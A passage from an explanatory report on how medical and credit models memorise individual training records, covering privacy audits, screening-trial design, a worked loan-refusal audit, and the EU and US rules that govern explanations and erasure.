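The study also measures the combined influence of all of a patient's earlier records. In the two ECG datasets, patients had on average between three and four ECGs for training. Removing only one ECG might have changed nothing, as with the near-duplicate photographs, so these results show that predictions depended on one person's records, but not necessarily on one training example.

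### Protecting records and protecting patients

In the audit, stronger differential privacy lowered every patient's exposure. But at the strictest setting, an ε of 1 per record, some patients were easier to detect than the guarantee allows for a single record, because the guarantee does not cover all of a patient's records together.

*Memorisation bias in medical AI* compares the record and the patient as privacy units on the ECG datasets, using smaller models. With an ε of 1 per record, a substantial share of later records still showed significant changes. With the patient as the unit, at most two later records were affected in one dataset and none in the other, at every ε from 1 to 1,000.

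An ε of 1,000 gives no useful theoretical guarantee, so the protection at that setting must have come from how the training worked in practice. To make the patient the unit of privacy, the researchers kept only each person's latest training record, which discarded about 70% of the ECGs. This left the models one record per patient to memorize, and clipping and noise further limited that record's effect. Discarding so much data also caused some of the lost accuracy. Clipping the combined gradient of all of a patient's records would keep more of the data.

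A model that makes safe predictions for returning patients may still be vulnerable to attackers. At the weakest patient-level privacy setting in the smaller dataset, predictions still changed significantly for 74,070 earlier records, and membership inference exploits this kind of change. Patient-level privacy also protects people less than intended if a hospital has entered one person under two identities, or if relatives have similar records.

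### Recalling a patient or inferring a condition

A model that predicts an undisclosed illness may have memorized the patient's record or made a good clinical inference. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these explanations. They tested EHRMamba2, which reads a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, and generates the codes likely to come next. Its training dataset was public, so they could check its output against real training records.

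| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Generate the next 100 codes for 3,000 training patients and compare them with the real ones | Longer prompts gave closer matches, but the closest were mostly routine laboratory results |
| Sensitive conditions | Remove codes directly related to a stigmatized condition and see whether the model generates it | No positive predictions from age alone, but up to 202 per category from 50 codes |
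| Probing | Train a classifier to find sensitive conditions in the model's internal summary of a patient | Close to guessing, even with some training patients' data |
| Membership | Compare the model's confidence on training and test patients | No significant difference |
| Perturbation | Change the age in a prompt that produced a sensitive condition | Similar predictions for similar ages |
| Subgroups | Repeat tests for patients over 85 and for codes that occur only once | No positive predictions for the over-85s, but two rare codes raised concern |

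The sensitive-conditions test covered infectious diseases, substance abuse and mental illness. Tonekaboni and colleagues counted a prediction as positive if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the histories generated from one prompt. With the first 50 codes of each record as the prompt, 41% to 72% of the positive predictions were correct, depending on the category, although only about 5% to 7% of patients had such a condition. The model still missed most cases, finding 11% of the patients with a mental illness and 2% of those with an infectious disease.

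Correct predictions alone don't show memorization. When one patient's prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, the model often predicted HIV, which is reasonable because low counts are common in people with HIV. Another prompt described only a 48-year-old with a history of falls who came to the emergency department and soon went home. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the histories it generated. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged this case for further checks because nothing in the prompt clearly suggested alcohol abuse.

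The perturbation test is meant to settle such cases. If a sensitive prediction disappears when the patient's age changes, the main text treats that as a sign of memorization, while an appendix says the opposite. Neither interpretation is reliable. Substance abuse varies with age, so a model that had learned only the general pattern would also change its prediction, while a model that had memorized a patient's unusual combination of codes might make the same prediction at any age.

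Tonekaboni and colleagues checked the test on an artificial model with a built-in rule. Sequences beginning with the digits 0 and 1 always led to a rare digit, and changing the first digit cut this to about 2.5% of the generated sequences. The test worked only because the researchers changed the exact detail the model relied on. With a real patient, they would not know which detail that was.

The two rare codes that raised concern were for dependence on sedatives and for a mild manic episode. Both codes already indicate a sensitive condition, so the model may have predicted it without having memorized the patient's data. The membership result is also weak reassurance, because the test used no comparison models and looked only for a difference across all patients, so it could miss a few highly exposed people.

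### What each design can establish

The two 2026 studies compare models trained with and without a patient's data, so they can attribute a change to that data. Their sets of models are very similar, but the audit queries a model with a training record, while the later study uses a new record from the same person. The tests by Tonekaboni and colleagues need only one trained model and so take far less compute, but they can't show what the model would have predicted without the patient's data.

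A developer could use the tests that take little compute to find suspicious cases, then retrain to check them. For the patient with the falls, they would train several models without that person's records. If these models also predicted alcohol abuse about 31% of the time, the original prediction was an inference. If the rate fell to 5%, the original model was relying on that patient's record.

None of the three studies measures how one patient's record affects another patient's diagnosis, which the clinic with the rare tumour needs to know. Researchers could look for this effect without training any new models. They could divide the models from the two 2026 studies by whether they had trained on a particular patient with a rare condition, then compare the two groups' predictions for other patients with that condition.

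### Screening programmes that serve the people they trained on

Memorisation bias could matter most in screening, because healthy people return every few years and a new cancer is a change from their earlier images. According to *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Germany's breast screening programme uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now serves. The study did not test mammograms, so its results do not show whether women in that programme are affected.

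The risk also depends on how the model's output is used. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed letting a model classify the mammograms it is confident about and referring the rest to a radiologist. If the model had memorized a woman's healthy images, it might confidently classify a mammogram with an early cancer as normal, and no radiologist would check it.

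Withdrawing AI from every woman whose images helped train it could do more harm than the bias. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the German PRAIM study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI and 5.7 without. Women who contributed images would lose this benefit, if it applies to them. To exclude them, the programme would also need a list of who they are, which removing names from the training data was supposed to prevent. If most of the population had contributed, few women could still be screened with AI.

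A programme could instead train one model on women born on odd days of the month and another on women born on even days, then use each model only for the other group. No model would assess a woman whose images it was trained on, and the clinic could choose the right model from her date of birth without a list of contributors. But each model would have half the data, which could make it less accurate, especially on rare cancers.

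### What a prospective trial would have to measure

Existing screening studies were not designed to detect this bias. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the report on PRAIM, covers more than 460,000 women at 12 sites in a real-world setting, so it is good evidence about the programme as a whole. But an overall detection rate cannot show whether the model does worse for women whose earlier images were in its training data.

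A trial of memorisation bias would need a record of whose images the model had trained on, and those women should be chosen at random. Otherwise, they might differ from other women in age, health or how often they attend screening. The trial would also have to report new cancers separately from unchanged results, because women whose results had not changed would make the model look better than it is. PRAIM allowed updates to the AI during the study. If a trial of memorisation bias did the same, it would need to record which version read each mammogram, since an update could add a woman's images to the training data.

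The trial would have to continue long enough to find the cancers that the model missed. Many of these would be interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's system in Britain's National Health Service, followed women for 39 months in its retrospective part. When the researchers later ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they found that its decision threshold needed adjusting. In a trial of memorisation bias, researchers should set the threshold using data from women who did not contribute training data, because contributors' results may be inflated.

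Whether the model's bias harms women depends on the radiologists' final decisions as well as the model's predictions. Radiologists who catch the cancers that the model misses spend extra time, but the women are not harmed. Trusting the model when it misses a cancer could delay treatment.

Such a trial would be large but possible. Suppose the model finds 80% of cancers in women who did not contribute and 75% in those who did. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the trial would need about 1,100 cancers in each group, or roughly 160,000 women per group at PRAIM's rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 screens. If the difference were one percentage point, the trial would need about 3.8 million women per group.

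Using the two models based on odd and even birthdays would make the trial much smaller. Both could read every contributor's new mammogram, but only one would have trained on her earlier images. If they disagreed on 15% of cancers, about 470 cancers among 70,000 women would be enough to detect the five-point difference. In the first such study, radiologists could work as usual, and neither model would affect anyone's care.

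## Auditing a decision and what the law requires

An auditor with full access to a bank's or hospital's files can often find out whether a disputed decision depended on one training record, but the person affected usually can't. Neither EU nor US law clearly gives that person a right to know.

In an invented case, an oyster farmer applies for a €15,000 loan. The bank's model puts her risk of default at 24%, and the bank automatically refuses anyone above 10%. She complains, and an auditor investigates. The auditor needs the following:

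| Item | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The applicant's data exactly as the model received them | Reproducing the refusal |
| The weights of the version that refused her | Reproducing the refusal and calculating attribution scores |
| The training data from that time, including any pretraining data | Finding and removing records |
| The training code and settings | Retraining in the same way |
| The random seeds and data order | Repeating the bank's own run (average effects don't require them) |
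| Computing time | Running the training hundreds of times |
| The original loan files | Checking whether a decisive record is correct |

The model version matters because, as Ganesh and colleagues point out, every model update involves new arbitrary choices. If the bank has replaced its model since the refusal, an audit of the new one could produce a different result.

### The audit, step by step

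1. The auditor runs the saved model on the applicant's saved data and gets the same refusal.
2. The auditor checks whether her case is rare. Her income arrives in two payments a year, which is true of only a few dozen of the 200,000 borrowers in the training data, so a single record could plausibly matter.
3. Two attribution methods rank the training records by their effect on her score. The auditor shortlists the highest-ranked records and adds the borrowers most like her, because attribution can miss a record that the model has memorized well. The shortlist has 30 records.
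4. The auditor trains 40 models on all the data and 40 without the shortlist, each with a new seed. The applicant is refused by 36 of the first 40 (90%) and 6 of the others (15%). When the auditor removes 30 random records instead, 35 of 40 models still refuse her.
5. The auditor tests half of the shortlist, keeps the half that matters and repeats this until one record is left. It belongs to another oyster farmer, whose loan is marked as a default. With only his record removed, 8 of 40 models refuse her (20%).
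6. The auditor checks his original file and finds that he repaid the loan in full. A clerk had entered someone else's default under his name.

This takes about 320 training runs. At ten minutes each, they would take one processor just over two days. The same audit would be impractical for a large language model.

The record's influence on the refusal is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.08. By the same reasoning as for the rare tumour, at least 78% (0.70/0.90) of the models that refuse her would have approved her without the record. If the bank's model is typical of these runs, the mistake probably caused her refusal. That could matter in a civil case, where the usual standard of proof is "more likely than not".

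Step 5 can fail if the shortlist contains near-duplicates. If removing either half of the shortlist leaves the prediction unchanged but removing both halves changes it, the auditor should report that the prediction depends on several records. If removing the whole shortlist has no effect, the auditor can conclude only that the search found no decisive record.

The bank should correct the record, retrain the model and reconsider the application. Even if the default had been real, a loan officer should have reviewed a refusal that depended on one borrower. An audit of a missed diagnosis would follow the same steps, but because of memorisation bias, the shortlist should include the patient's own earlier records.

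### What an outsider can learn from queries

An applicant who can only query the model can change her own details and see whether the answer changes. She might find that the model would approve her if her income arrived monthly. She learns which of her details matter, but not which training records made them matter. If tiny changes reverse the answer, she also learns that her case is borderline.

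She can't measure the effect of removing a record, because she has neither the records nor the means to retrain the bank's model. Even if the other farmer gave her his file, membership inference could at best suggest that the bank had trained on it.

An outside auditor could do more if the bank cooperated. The bank could train models with and without the records it shortlisted, and the auditor could query them without seeing any personal records. The auditor would still have to trust the bank to choose the shortlist honestly and remove the right records.

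### Explanations that expose someone else

If the bank told the applicant that its refusal depended on another oyster farmer's default, she could probably guess who he was, even without his name, and she would also believe something false about him.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick, in *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models* (2019), studied systems that explain each prediction by showing the training records with the most influence on it, as estimated by an influence function. They first submitted records from the training data, and the system often returned the submitted record as the explanation, which confirmed that the record had been used in training. The table gives the share of training records exposed this way.

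| Group | 1 record shown | 5 records shown | 10 records shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dog and fish photographs | 26% | 36% | 39% |
| Photographs containing birds | 64% | 85% | 90% |
| Lionfish | 9% | 42% | 51% |
| All hospital patients | 34% | 64% | 77% |
| Patients aged 0–10 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Patients aged 0–20 | 20% | 58% | 92% |

Unusual records were generally more exposed, but lionfish and patients aged 0–20 were less exposed than average when the system showed only one record. Patients in this age group made up less than 0.1% of datasets with about 4,000 records, so their figures come from at most about four people per dataset.

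The researchers then tried to collect as much of the training data as possible. With random inputs, 1,000 queries that each returned ten records recovered under 2% of the photographs and about 3% of the patients. Realistic inputs recovered far more. An attacker could also submit each recovered record as a new query and follow the explanations from one record to the next. When each query returned five records, the largest group connected in this way contained 10% to 30% of the training data, depending on the model. Many records never appeared in any explanation, so this method could not recover all of the data.

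A bank that explains one refusal to one applicant doesn't allow thousands of queries. But when the refusal depends on a single unusual borrower, even one explanation of this kind exposes that borrower.

Explanations that mention only the applicant's own details are safer but can still leak information about the training data. In another experiment by Shokri, Strobel and Zick, an attacker used the model's sensitivity to each input to infer whether a person's record was in that data. This worked better than guessing, though not as well as an attack that used the model's full list of probabilities.

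### Explaining a refusal without showing the record

The bank could disclose only the number of decisive records. Telling the applicant that her refusal depended on one past loan would give her good grounds to ask for a human review, but she couldn't check whether that loan's record was correct. Even a count can reveal private information, because someone who submitted the other farmer's details could learn that the data contain exactly one such borrower. Adding noise to the count for differential privacy wouldn't solve this, because the noise would have to hide the difference between one record and none, which the applicant needs to know.

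A trusted auditor is a better solution for serious decisions. The auditor sees the records and tells the applicant only that her refusal depended on incorrect data, which the bank has now corrected. She has to trust the auditor, and one more person sees the other farmer's file, but she gets a remedy without learning who he is. Audits should cover only real decisions, so that nobody can use them to search the training data.

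### Which rules apply

The table shows the position in December 2026. The GDPR is the EU's general data protection law, and the AI Act is its law on AI systems.

| Rule | Status | Does it cover dependence on one record? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: explanation of automated decisions | Binding | Not directly. It covers how the decision used the applicant's own data |
| GDPR: accuracy, correction and erasure | Binding | It covers errors in the record, but only the person it describes can request correction or erasure |
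| EU Opinion 28/2024 on anonymous models | Guidance to authorities | It covers exposure of one person, but not the effect on someone else's decision |
| AI Act, Article 10: data quality | Adopted, not yet applicable | It covers errors in training data, with no test for dependence |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation | Formally applicable, with little effect before December 2027 | Unclear |
| US rules on credit refusals | Binding | No |
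| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | Binding | It may cover exposure of one patient |
| International principles for medical AI | Voluntary | No |

### Explanation rights under the GDPR

The main ruling on explanations is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment told her little more than that it had weighted certain data about her equally.

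According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, the company must describe the procedure it actually used so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm alone isn't enough. The company could, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

The oyster farmer could therefore learn that her irregular income counted against her. The ruling does not require the bank to tell her that the model learned this from one other borrower.

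It does support using a trusted auditor. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal other people's protected data or trade secrets, it must give the information to a data protection authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The GDPR already lets data protection authorities obtain all the personal data they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of secrecy. An authority could therefore run the audit described above if it had the expertise and chose to.

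This right to an explanation mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement. In an earlier case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide on a contract. The rule would usually not cover a diagnosis if a doctor consults a model but makes the decision.

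The GDPR also requires organizations to keep personal data accurate, which is probably the most direct legal way to get the false default corrected. The other farmer can demand a correction, but he has no reason to suspect that the mistake affects a stranger. The applicant, who does have a reason to look for the mistake, has no right to see his record, but an authority could act on her complaint without showing her the record.

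### Anonymous models and erasure

People can ask for their data to be erased in certain circumstances. This right may extend to a trained model, depending on whether the model still contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, gives guidance on this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It expects the authorities to take "utmost account" of the opinion.

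A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant "for any data subject". A hospital model could therefore fail this standard by exposing one patient with a rare tumour, even if its average risk is low. The EDPB lists the uniqueness of training records as a relevant factor and membership inference as a suitable test. It also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

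An audit like the oyster farmer's would be relevant here, because a record that strongly influences someone else's result always leaks some information about its presence in the training data. But authorities must also consider who could realistically obtain that information. They may require less testing of a model that only a bank's employees can use than of a public one. If a developer's documents don't show that its measures are effective, an authority may find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

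The opinion does not analyse the GDPR's rules on automated decisions or its special rules on health data. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes an unresolved conflict between the right to have data erased and models that have already learned from it.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for systems that assess people's creditworthiness and to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices that need outside approval.

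The Act covers systems on the market before these dates only if their design later changes significantly, so it might never cover the bank's current model. The false default would be the kind of error that Article 10 is meant to prevent, but a developer could check the overall quality of 200,000 records without discovering that one of them determines somebody's loan. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues note that the Act sets no thresholds for memorization or membership inference.

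Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organization that uses the system must provide the explanation, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organizations. The right isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so it could help the applicant even if a loan officer had made the final decision. A decisive training record might count as a "main element", but the article's wording leaves this unclear.

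Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 under *Article 113*, which sets the start dates. But it covers only certain high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply until December 2027, so applicants probably can't rely on it before then. Article 86 generally doesn't cover diagnostic medical devices, because they are on a different list.

The 2026 amendment also created a form of public audit. The EU's AI Office can order companies to give it access to their systems and to keep relevant data, and it can appoint independent experts. These powers cover AI systems on very large online platforms and some systems built on general-purpose models, but not an ordinary bank's credit model or a hospital's image classifier.

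### US credit rules and medical guidance

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. These must be the main factors the lender actually considered or scored. "Irregular income" could satisfy this rule even if the model had learned to penalize irregular income from one false record, because the official commentary doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Applicants can dispute errors in their own credit reports, but they can't dispute an error in another person's report that was used to train the model.

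HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has two standards for treating records as de-identified. Either an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small, or the holder removes 18 kinds of identifier and doesn't know of any way the remaining information could identify someone. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues argue that evidence of a model reproducing patient information could undermine the second standard, though it is uncertain how the law applies to models.

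In 2021, medical device regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published ten voluntary principles for machine learning. One is that training and test data should be independent, including at the level of patients. This is good practice for estimating accuracy on new patients, but it can't reveal memorisation bias, so developers would need a second test on later records from patients in the training data.

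### Proposals

Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues propose that developers of clinical models test for membership inference and data extraction before release and continue afterwards. They want the strictness of the tests to depend on what a model could reveal and how much an attacker would need to know beforehand. They acknowledge that developers still lack clear criteria for when a leak requires action.

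Ganesh and colleagues argue that Canadian anti-discrimination law could treat a hiring model as discriminatory if its decisions are more arbitrary for a protected group. This argument would help when many members of a group are affected, but not when one applicant's result depends on one record.

A simpler reform would require organizations to keep the exact model version, training data and code for as long as people can challenge the model's decisions. Without these files, a court could not repeat the training with and without the other farmer's record to learn why the bank refused the oyster farmer. Keeping them would mean storing personal data for longer, so only auditors, authorities and courts should have access.
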